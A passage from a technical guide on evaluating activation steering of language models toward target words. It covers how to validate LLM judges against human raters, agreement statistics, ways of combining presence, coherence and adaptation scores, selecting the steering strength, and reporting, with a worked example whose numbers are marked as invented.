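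The annotators and the judge also seem to have worked from different material. The annotators read the prefix and the continuation, with two worked examples for each score, while the judge's printed prompt includes the baseline but no examples. Agreement between the judge and the annotators was lowest for abstract targets such as "belief" and "ambiguity", where it can be unclear whether a paraphrase counts as the target. The annotators also disagreed most with each other on those texts.

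### Larger checks on presence and fluency

On a scale from 0 to 2, a disagreement between 0 and 2 is worse than one between 1 and 2. Linear kappa takes this into account by comparing the average distance between the two scores with the average distance expected by chance:

$$\kappa_{\text{lin}} = 1 - \frac{\text{observed average distance}}{\text{average distance expected by chance}}$$

In the largest of these checks, Macocco and colleagues divided about 1,200 randomly chosen continuations among themselves and scored them using the judge's instructions, without knowing which model or method had produced each text.

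| Criterion | Same score | 1 apart | 2 apart | Exact agreement | Linear kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 992 | 141 | 55 | 84% | 0.779 |
| Fluency | 1,004 | 169 | 15 | 85% | 0.620 |
| Relation to the instruction | 817 | 326 | 45 | 69% | 0.456 |

Exact agreement is slightly higher for fluency than for the concept, but kappa is much lower for fluency. This is because fluency scores vary less, so chance produces much more of the agreement. Based on the counts, the judge's scores differ from the human scores by an average of 0.17 for fluency and 0.21 for the concept. Based on the kappas, the average differences expected by chance are about 0.44 and 0.96. Reporting only the 85% exact agreement would make the fluency judge look better than it is.

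When scoring a text's relation to the instruction, the judge gave a 2 in 176 cases where the human rater gave a 1. Most of these texts only elaborated on the instruction, as when "Explain a belief" led to a definition of the word "belief". The printed rubric explicitly assigns such texts a 1, so the judge apparently failed to apply a rule it was given. A judge of steered text could similarly give full marks for making sense to any continuation that stays near the prompt's topic. The set of human-scored texts should therefore include several like "a slice of umbrella", which stay on topic but make no sense.

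Macocco and colleagues report an average linear kappa of 0.82 between human raters on 30 shared texts. Outside raters would probably agree less, because these raters were the researchers themselves and presumably knew the rubric well. Thirty texts is also a small sample.

Xenos and colleagues had 23 people rate 296 texts covering ten concepts and five conditions, including no steering. They left out concepts such as punctuation marks because successful steering toward those looks just like damaged text. The judge was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The table gives the judge's rank correlation with the human ratings and how often people gave the same score on the 94 texts that more than one person rated.

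| Criterion | Judge and people: rank correlation | People: exact agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 0.548 | 54.8% |
| Relation to the instruction | 0.548 | 67.4% |
| Fluency | 0.194 | 71.1% |

Xenos and colleagues attribute the low correlation for fluency to the judge being stricter than people. People gave the top score of 2 to 228 of the 296 texts, while the judge gave a 1 to 175, so at least 107 texts received a 2 from people and a 1 from the judge. A high correlation is hard to reach when so many human scores are at the top of the scale.

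Strictness doesn't seem to fully explain the low correlation, though. If the judge ranked the texts as people did and only set a higher bar for the top score, the correlation could still reach about 0.45 with these proportions, counting each score as either "top" or "below top". The remaining gap probably reflects disagreement about which texts are less fluent, including noise in the human ratings, since a single person rated 202 of the texts.

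They also report Gwet's AC2, an agreement measure that is less sensitive than kappa to lopsided scores. Agreement between people was 0.780 for fluency, 0.796 for relation to the instruction and 0.508 for the concept. People agreed well on fluency mostly because they found nearly everything fluent, so the result gives little information about whether they, or the judge, can identify the few texts that aren't.

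Even so, the judge's average scores ranked the five conditions in the same order as the human averages. Errors on individual texts can cancel out when scores are averaged over dozens of texts. A judge of this quality may be good enough to compare steering methods, but not to decide whether a particular text has passed.

### When two judges agree

A second LLM judge costs far less than a panel of people, but it shows only whether the two judges agree with each other, not whether they agree with people. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) used GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash 2.5 to score texts from 72 combinations of concept, model, vector and steering function. The concepts included London, anger and weddings, and every text continued the words "I think".

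The two judges, Gemini and GPT-4o-mini, ranked the texts similarly but used the scale very differently. Their scores had a correlation of 0.84, but Krippendorff's alpha, which also penalises differences in level, was only 0.23. Gemini's scores averaged 0.40 and GPT-4o-mini's averaged 0.22. After Jafari and colleagues rescaled each judge's scores to the same mean and spread, alpha rose to 0.85.

They also report an intraclass correlation of 0.78 (95% interval 0.67 to 0.86) and describe it as a measure of absolute agreement. But their $F$ statistic of 8.02 gives that value through the formula $(F - 1)/(F + 1)$, which ignores any constant difference between judges. The correlation is therefore evidence that the judges rank items similarly, but not that they give similar scores.

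The difference in level is a serious problem for experimenters who count passes, because a cut-off of 0.3 would pass far more texts with Gemini than with GPT-4o-mini. Pass rates from studies with different judges are therefore not comparable. Rescaling the scores doesn't fix this, because it can't establish which judge's cut-off matches the one people would use.

Agreement between judges also can't reveal errors they share. If both models give credit to a repetitive loop because it contains the target word, they will agree and both be wrong. Jafari and colleagues had no human ratings and treated the judges' scores as the truth, so their results don't rule this out.

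### Adaptation judges remain untested

None of these checks validates a judge of adaptation. Wang and colleagues' judge comes closest, but it rates a shift in meaning, so a plain substitution such as "clinic downtown" can count as a success. Zeng and colleagues report a kappa of 0.62 between their judge and human raters, but for qualities such as happiness.

In the one direct attempt, Hanna and Ameisen had to discard their judge's answers on adaptation. Newer models may do better, and comparing two short texts may be easier than answering the four questions in their rubric. Until someone tests this, human ratings should be the default for adaptation, and a judge's scores need checking each time.

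### A protocol for testing the judge

1. Tune the rubric on about 100 texts, then freeze the wording, the judge model and its settings. Keep those texts out of the test.
2. Draw 300 new texts, 60 from each of five steering strengths, with zero as one of them. Within each strength, take similar numbers from each level of the judge's adaptation score. For strength zero, splice the target into a second unsteered sample.
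3. Have two people who didn't write the rubric score every text in random order. Hide the steering strength, the method and the judge's scores from them. A third person settles disagreements.
4. Show the material in the same stages as the judge's calls, starting with the output alone, and don't let raters go back.
5. Include control texts with known answers, such as a loop that must get 0 for fluency and two identical texts that must get 0 for adaptation. Write down in advance which failures exclude a rater.
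6. Fix the lowest acceptable agreement before anyone sees the ratings, for example a linear kappa of 0.6 on each criterion. If the judge falls short on one criterion, people score that criterion.

The staged screens, blind raters and control texts follow Xenos and colleagues. Their raters each scored 17 or 18 texts in about half an hour, so two ratings for each of 300 texts would take about 17 hours in total. Rating adaptation would add to this, because raters have to compare two texts.

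The number of texts determines how precise the kappa is. For a random sample of $n$ texts, its standard error is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}(\kappa) \approx \frac{1}{1 - p_e}\sqrt{\frac{p_o(1 - p_o)}{n}}$$

With the values from the 200 AutoLexSteer texts, the 95% margin of error would be about ±0.26 for 30 texts, ±0.14 for 100 and ±0.08 for 300, so 30 texts are too few to distinguish a mediocre judge from an excellent one. The threshold of 0.6 is a convention. Macocco and colleagues cite values above 0.60 as "substantial" agreement and near 0.80 as "very good". The threshold should not exceed the agreement between two people on the same texts.

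Sampling by score level is necessary because adapted texts may be rare. If the judge finds adaptation in 5% of 5,000 outputs, a random sample of 200 will contain only about ten of them. Suppose the experimenter instead draws 100 texts that the judge called adapted and 100 that it didn't. People confirm 70 of the first group and find adaptation in 4 of the second. The estimated true rate is then

$$0.05 \times 0.70 + 0.95 \times 0.04 = 0.073$$

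The judge labeled 5% of the outputs as adapted, but the reweighted estimate is 7.3%, and the judge missed more than half of the adapted texts. Any kappa computed from such a sample needs the same reweighting, because the sample has a much higher share of adapted texts than the full set of outputs.

The experimenter should also calculate agreement separately for each steering strength. A judge can be reliable on mildly steered text but too lenient on the repetitive text that strong steering can produce, which would make strong steering look better than it is. With 60 texts per strength, only large differences in agreement will be detectable.

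A judge may also leave some texts unscored. Xenos and colleagues lost 4 of 300 texts to failed judge calls, which is too few to matter much. But the judge used by Macocco and colleagues often failed to score how well texts followed toxic prompts because of its safety training. If a judge refuses to score texts about a target such as "weapon", leaving them out could bias the result for that word, so people should score them instead.

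## Combining the scores and choosing the steering strength

Once every output has scores for presence, coherence and adaptation, the experimenter has to turn them into one number for each steering strength. Averaging each criterion separately is misleading because it loses track of which outputs passed which checks. For two criteria with pass rates $a$ and $b$,

$$\max(0,\; a+b-1) \;\le\; \text{share that passes both} \;\le\; \min(a,\,b)$$

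If 60% of outputs contain the target word and 50% are coherent, the share that meet both criteria can be anywhere from 10% to 50%. It would be 30% if the criteria were independent, but with steering they rarely are, because the steering strengths that make the word common also tend to make the text incoherent.

### Four ways to combine scores

Suppose each output gets three scores from 0 to 2, for the target, relevance to the prompt and fluency, in that order.

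| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Joint success (no score below 1) | Single label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | yes | successful |
| 2, 1, 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 | yes | successful |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | successful |
| 0, 2, 2 | 1.33 | 0 | no | under-steered |
| 2, 2, 0 | 1.33 | 0 | no | over-steered |

The arithmetic mean is the worst choice here because it gives a good unsteered text without the target word a score of 1.33, which is higher than the score it gives a mediocre text that meets all three criteria.

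The harmonic mean of three scores is

$$H = \frac{3}{1/s_1 + 1/s_2 + 1/s_3}$$

and counts as 0 if any score is 0. It is stricter than the arithmetic mean, but high scores can still make up for a low one. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, use it with scores from 0 to 4, where a text with 1 for the concept and 4 for everything else gets 2. For one group of targets, unsteered Gemma-2-9B averaged 1.16 for the concept but 1.38 on the combined score.

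The experimenter also has to combine the scores within each output before averaging over outputs, because averaging first can give a positive result even when every output's combined score is 0. Suppose half the outputs score 2, 2, 0 and the other half 0, 2, 2. Every output has a harmonic mean of 0, but the average scores are 1, 2 and 1, and their harmonic mean is 1.2.

The joint success rate is the share of outputs that pass every criterion. It is the easiest number to interpret, and it suits a target word because the word is either present or absent. But it depends on where the experimenter sets the pass marks. In the table, requiring a 2 on every score would leave only one success.

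A single label for each output also shows what went wrong. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, GPT-5-nano labelled 1.4 million outputs from three small models, steered toward 150 targets on 50 prompts. An output was labelled under-steered if it answered the prompt coherently without the target, successful if it answered coherently with the target, and over-steered if it no longer answered coherently, whether or not it contained the target. Comparing the labels with human annotations on 600 of these outputs gave a kappa of 0.83.

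As strength increased, under-steering became steadily rarer and over-steering more common, while success rose and then fell. Success rates, apparently averaged over all strengths, ranged from 11% to 23% depending on the model and the type of vector. For surface-level targets, they ranged from 7% to 15%. Most of these targets concern formatting, but a few resemble the present task, such as using the word "key" at least twice.

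The judge records the labels as 0, 1 and 2, where 1 means success, so they can't be averaged. A mean of 1 could come from successes alone or from equal numbers of under-steered and over-steered texts. The scheme also has no label for a coherent text that contains the word but hasn't adapted to it, so an experimenter would have to add one to use the scheme for target words.

### Joint success in a study of figurative language

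In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) steered four models in six languages toward idiom, metaphor, irony and sarcasm while the models continued plain image captions. They report separate and joint rates for the same outputs. An output was a joint success if a judge found the intended figure of speech and scored coherence at 2 or more out of 4.

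For Qwen3-8B, with vectors built in the language of the output, steering raised joint success from 7.9% to 17.1% but lowered mean coherence from 3.77 to 3.02. Steering therefore more than doubled the share of usable outputs, which the coherence average alone would not show. The pass mark is lenient, however, because a text with a clear problem in its logic or organisation can still get a 2.

They also applied vectors built in one language to another, which gave 51,000 pairs of steered and unsteered outputs for Qwen3-8B:

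| | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Figure of speech present | 8.5% | 20.0% |
| Joint success | 8.5% | 17.9% |
| Coherence below 2 | 1.5% | 20.9% |

Steering damaged outputs more often when it failed to produce the figure of speech than when it succeeded. The figure appeared in 20.0% of steered outputs, and about one in ten of those were incoherent (2.1% of all steered outputs). Of the 80.0% without it, nearly one in four were incoherent (18.8% of all steered outputs). These rates pool many languages and figures of speech, so part of the pattern may come from combinations where steering only made the text incoherent.

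Joint success rose by 9.4 points and incoherent outputs by 19.4, so there were about two additional incoherent outputs for each additional success. That may be acceptable if someone can discard the incoherent outputs, but not if every output goes straight to a user. The rate of incoherent outputs should therefore be reported alongside the joint success rate.

### AxBench

The best-known composite score for steering comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tested a dozen methods on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts are machine-written descriptions of features found by sparse autoencoders, auxiliary models that split a layer's activity into components.

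For each concept, they drew ten instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a set of ordinary user requests, and generated answers of up to 128 tokens at 14 steering strengths. GPT-4o-mini gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it incorporates the concept, how well it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three, as the original paper specifies. Scores of 2, 1 and 2 therefore combine to 1.5, whereas the geometric mean would give 1.59. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept and reported the score on the other five.

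The next table gives some of the average scores. An answer's harmonic mean is either 0 or between 1 and 2, so each average also limits the share of answers that got at least 1 on all three scores.

| Method | Average score | Share of answers without a zero |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 45–89% |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.741 | 37–74% |
| LoRA (small set of trained weights) | 0.615 | 31–62% |
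| ReFT-r1 (trained steering vector) | 0.543 | 27–54% |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 12–24% |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 8–17% |

Even when the strength was tuned for each concept, at least three quarters of the answers steered with a difference of means failed completely on one of the three criteria. The reported scores also don't include an unsteered condition. Xenos and colleagues measured one on 50 AxBench concepts with three models and found scores between 0.159 and 0.169. If unsteered scores were similar in the original experiment, steering with sparse autoencoder features did not improve the average score.

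The judge is also imprecise. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports that five people each scored 30 outputs in the original check. Their scores correlated at 0.58 with the judge's and at 0.57 with each other's.

AxBench scores whether the answer relates to the instruction, but it has no score for adaptation, which is whether the words around the target prepare for it. An answer that gives good advice about job interviews and then ends with "Bring an umbrella umbrella" could get 1 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for a combined score of 1.2.

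### What later methods have reached

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains steering to imitate the effect of a prompt and reports higher AxBench scores than prompting at layer 20 of both models. The improvement comes from stronger expression of the concept. On the smaller model, the composite score rose even though relevance to the instruction dropped noticeably. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses the same harmonic mean and disputes the poor result for sparse autoencoders.

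These results concern broad concepts, and set words appear to be much harder. Xu and colleagues tested targets at three levels of detail, the most specific of which requires a fixed expression such as "hooray". Their combined scores for Gemma-2-9B on sentiment, out of 4, were:

| Method | General sentiment | Set expression |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.61 | 0.00 |
| Prompting without examples | 3.18 | 2.99 |
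| Difference of means | 2.92 | 0.08 |
| RePS | 3.21 | 1.64 |

RePS, introduced in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), trains a vector so that adding it makes responses with the target more likely and applying it negatively removes the target. RePS slightly beat prompting on general sentiment but scored little more than half as much as prompting on set expressions. The difference-of-means vectors conveyed the general sentiment well but almost never produced the required expression.

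The way Xu and colleagues chose the strength may explain part of this failure. Their dataset has only five validation questions per target. If a word appears in 5% of answers at some strength, there is a 77% chance that none of the five answers contains it. When every strength scores zero, the choice among them is arbitrary.

### Choosing the strength

The experimenter should choose the strength on one set of prompts and report results on another:

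1. Divide the prompts at random into a selection set and a test set, and keep all samples from one prompt together.
2. Generate outputs for the selection set at about eight strengths, from zero to well past the point where the text breaks down.
3. Plot presence, coherence, adaptation and the joint success rate against $\alpha$. Add strengths around the highest joint rate.
4. Choose the strength with the highest joint rate. If several are too close to tell apart, take the lowest of them.
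5. Run the test set once at that strength and once without steering.

Step 4 favors the lowest strength because too much steering can make the model write nonsense, which is usually worse than the ordinary text it writes with too little.

Some studies instead choose the setting with the strongest effect among those that meet a minimum standard of quality. For each model, Liu and colleagues chose the layer with the highest rate of figurative language among layers with a mean coherence above 2.5. But an average can meet the minimum even when many texts fail. If 65% of texts score 4 and 35% score 0, for example, the mean is 2.6.

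A minimum can also change which targets count toward the average. When Xenos and colleagues raised the minimum fluency and relevance ratings on AxBench from 1.4 to 1.5, one method's average gain over unsteered text rose from 96% to 119%, but only because the stricter minimum excluded concepts that the method handled poorly. To avoid this, an experimenter can keep words that fail the minimum in the average, using their unsteered scores.

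Missing scores have a similar effect. In a test of English metaphors, Liu and colleagues had 100 outputs at their highest steering strength, but the judge gave a valid verdict on only 77. It found a metaphor in 35 of them. That is 45.5% of the judged outputs but 35% of all outputs, the same as without steering. Some of the unjudged outputs may have contained metaphors, so the true rate could be between 35% and 58%.

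The experimenter also has to decide whether to use one strength for the whole model or one for each word. A single strength is simpler, but tuning one for each word usually works better, though it has to be repeated for every new word. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) shows how to test settings on targets that weren't used to choose them. For each of the 500 AxBench concepts, it chooses a training rate using only the other 499. An experimenter with 20 target words could likewise choose $\alpha$ for each word using only the other 19.

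Choosing a strength separately for every prompt takes the most compute. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* reduces the compute with a classifier that predicts from the model's internal states during the first few tokens whether the output will be under-steered, successful or over-steered. A search that generated full texts only at the 20 most promising strengths, and stopped at the first success, found about 98% of the successes of a full search with about 11% of the generated tokens. The search still needs a judge to recognise a success.

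### Why the best score over all strengths flatters a method

Every measured score is partly due to chance, and the highest of many scores is likely to be one that chance raised. Suppose a vector has a true success rate of 20% at each of 14 strengths, and an experimenter tests each strength on five prompts. AxBench uses the same numbers of strengths and prompts for selection. If the results are independent, the best of the 14 strengths will show a success rate of 53% on average. On five new prompts, the chosen strength will average 20%.

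Outputs at neighbouring strengths resemble each other, so the inflation is smaller in practice but doesn't disappear. It also favours methods with more settings to try. *Steering LLMs?* considers 20 strengths for each feature, while its prompting condition has nothing to tune. The comparison is fair only if the chosen strength is then tested on instructions that weren't used to choose it.

AxBench avoids the inflation by choosing the steering strength on five instructions and scoring it on others. With only five instructions to choose from, the chosen strength will often not be the best one, so AxBench scores may be lower than steering could achieve with careful tuning.

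Cowley and colleagues report each vector's highest score over all strengths. This does less harm in their study because they use the scores to check that the vectors work, not to rank methods. They noticed that a maximum over 15 strengths isn't comparable with a maximum over nine, so when they tested two larger models on nine strengths and half the prompts, they rescored the first model on those same strengths and prompts.

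Counting a prompt as a success if any steering strength works inflates the success rate even more. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* uses this measure for its full search and describes it as an upper bound. The rate is realistic only for someone who can generate a text at every strength and have a judge pick a good one.

### A worked evaluation

All texts and numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter steers a model toward "umbrella", in its everyday sense, on 100 selection prompts at strengths 2, 4 and 6. The model writes one greedy continuation for each prompt at each strength. The table shows eight outputs, each with the number of outputs of the same kind at each strength.

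| Output | Present | Coherent | Adapted | $\alpha=2$ | $\alpha=4$ | $\alpha=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "picked up a slice of toast and ate it on the way to the bus." | no | yes | no | 84 | 28 | 2 |
| "picked up her raincoat and ran for the bus." | no | yes | no | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| "saw the rain and went back for her umbrella." | yes | yes | yes | 4 | 32 | 8 |
| "his umbrella on the seat." | yes | yes | no | 4 | 9 | 4 |
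| "took a call from the umbrella company that ran her payroll." | yes | yes | no | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| "picked up a slice of umbrella and ate it on the way to the bus." | yes | no | no | 1 | 12 | 24 |
| "picked up an umbrella and an umbrella and an umbrella and an" | yes | no | yes | 0 | 4 | 50 |
| "umbr - the . wet of - rain . -" | no | no | no | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The output about the seat continues "Tom got off the train and left", where the baseline was "his bag on the seat." The others continue "Before she left the house, Nora". Adding up the rows gives the rates:

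| | $\alpha=2$ | $\alpha=4$ | $\alpha=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 10% | 60% | 90% |
| Coherence | 99% | 82% | 20% |
| Adaptation | 4% | 36% | 58% |
| Average of these three rates | 38% | 59% | 56% |
| Joint success | 4% | 32% | 8% |

Presence is highest at $\alpha=6$, but joint success is highest at $\alpha=4$. Adaptation also peaks at 6, because the looping texts contain "an umbrella" and pass the adaptation check just for using the right article. The average of the three rates is almost the same at strengths 4 and 6, although strength 4 produces four times as many good texts.

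At $\alpha=4$, the joint rate excludes the nine outputs, like the one about Tom's seat, where the sentence didn't need to change. The experimenter reports that 32% of outputs adapted successfully and, separately, that another 9% needed no change.

The experimenter chooses $\alpha=4$ and runs 200 new prompts. Joint success is 56 out of 200, or 28%, compared with 0 out of 200 without steering. A small drop from the selection set is normal, since the chosen strength probably scored a little higher there by chance.

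For a success rate $\hat{p}$ from $n$ prompts with one output each, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. It gives 22% to 35% for the steered model and 0% to 2% for the unsteered one. The simpler formula $\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$ would give the unsteered model an interval of zero width, as if 200 failures proved that success was impossible.

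With several outputs per prompt, the Wilson interval is too narrow. The experimenter can instead draw prompts at random with replacement, keep all outputs of each drawn prompt, recompute the joint rate, and repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The same method works for a harmonic mean. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* recomputes its composite score in every resample and uses the same resample for all strengths, so that differences between strengths don't come from drawing different prompts.

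A confidence interval computed by resampling prompts doesn't measure how much the results vary across target words. To make a claim about words in general, the experimenter needs to test many words and resample those as well.

### What a report should state

- The target words, with their accepted forms and intended senses, how the experimenter chose them, and which ones were dropped.
- The model, the layer, the token positions, the length of the vector, the decoding settings and the limit on output length.
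- Every strength tried, the rule for choosing one, whether the choice was made per model, per word or per prompt, and the number of selection and test prompts.
- Presence, coherence, adaptation and joint success at every strength on the selection prompts, including zero, with the pass mark for each criterion.
- The same four rates on the test prompts, with a confidence interval for joint success and the share of outputs where the sentence needed no change.
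- Results on the test prompts for the control conditions, including plain prompting.
- Who or what scored the outputs, how well the judge agreed with people on each criterion, and how many scores were missing.
- A random sample of outputs at the chosen strength, with their baselines, including the failures.
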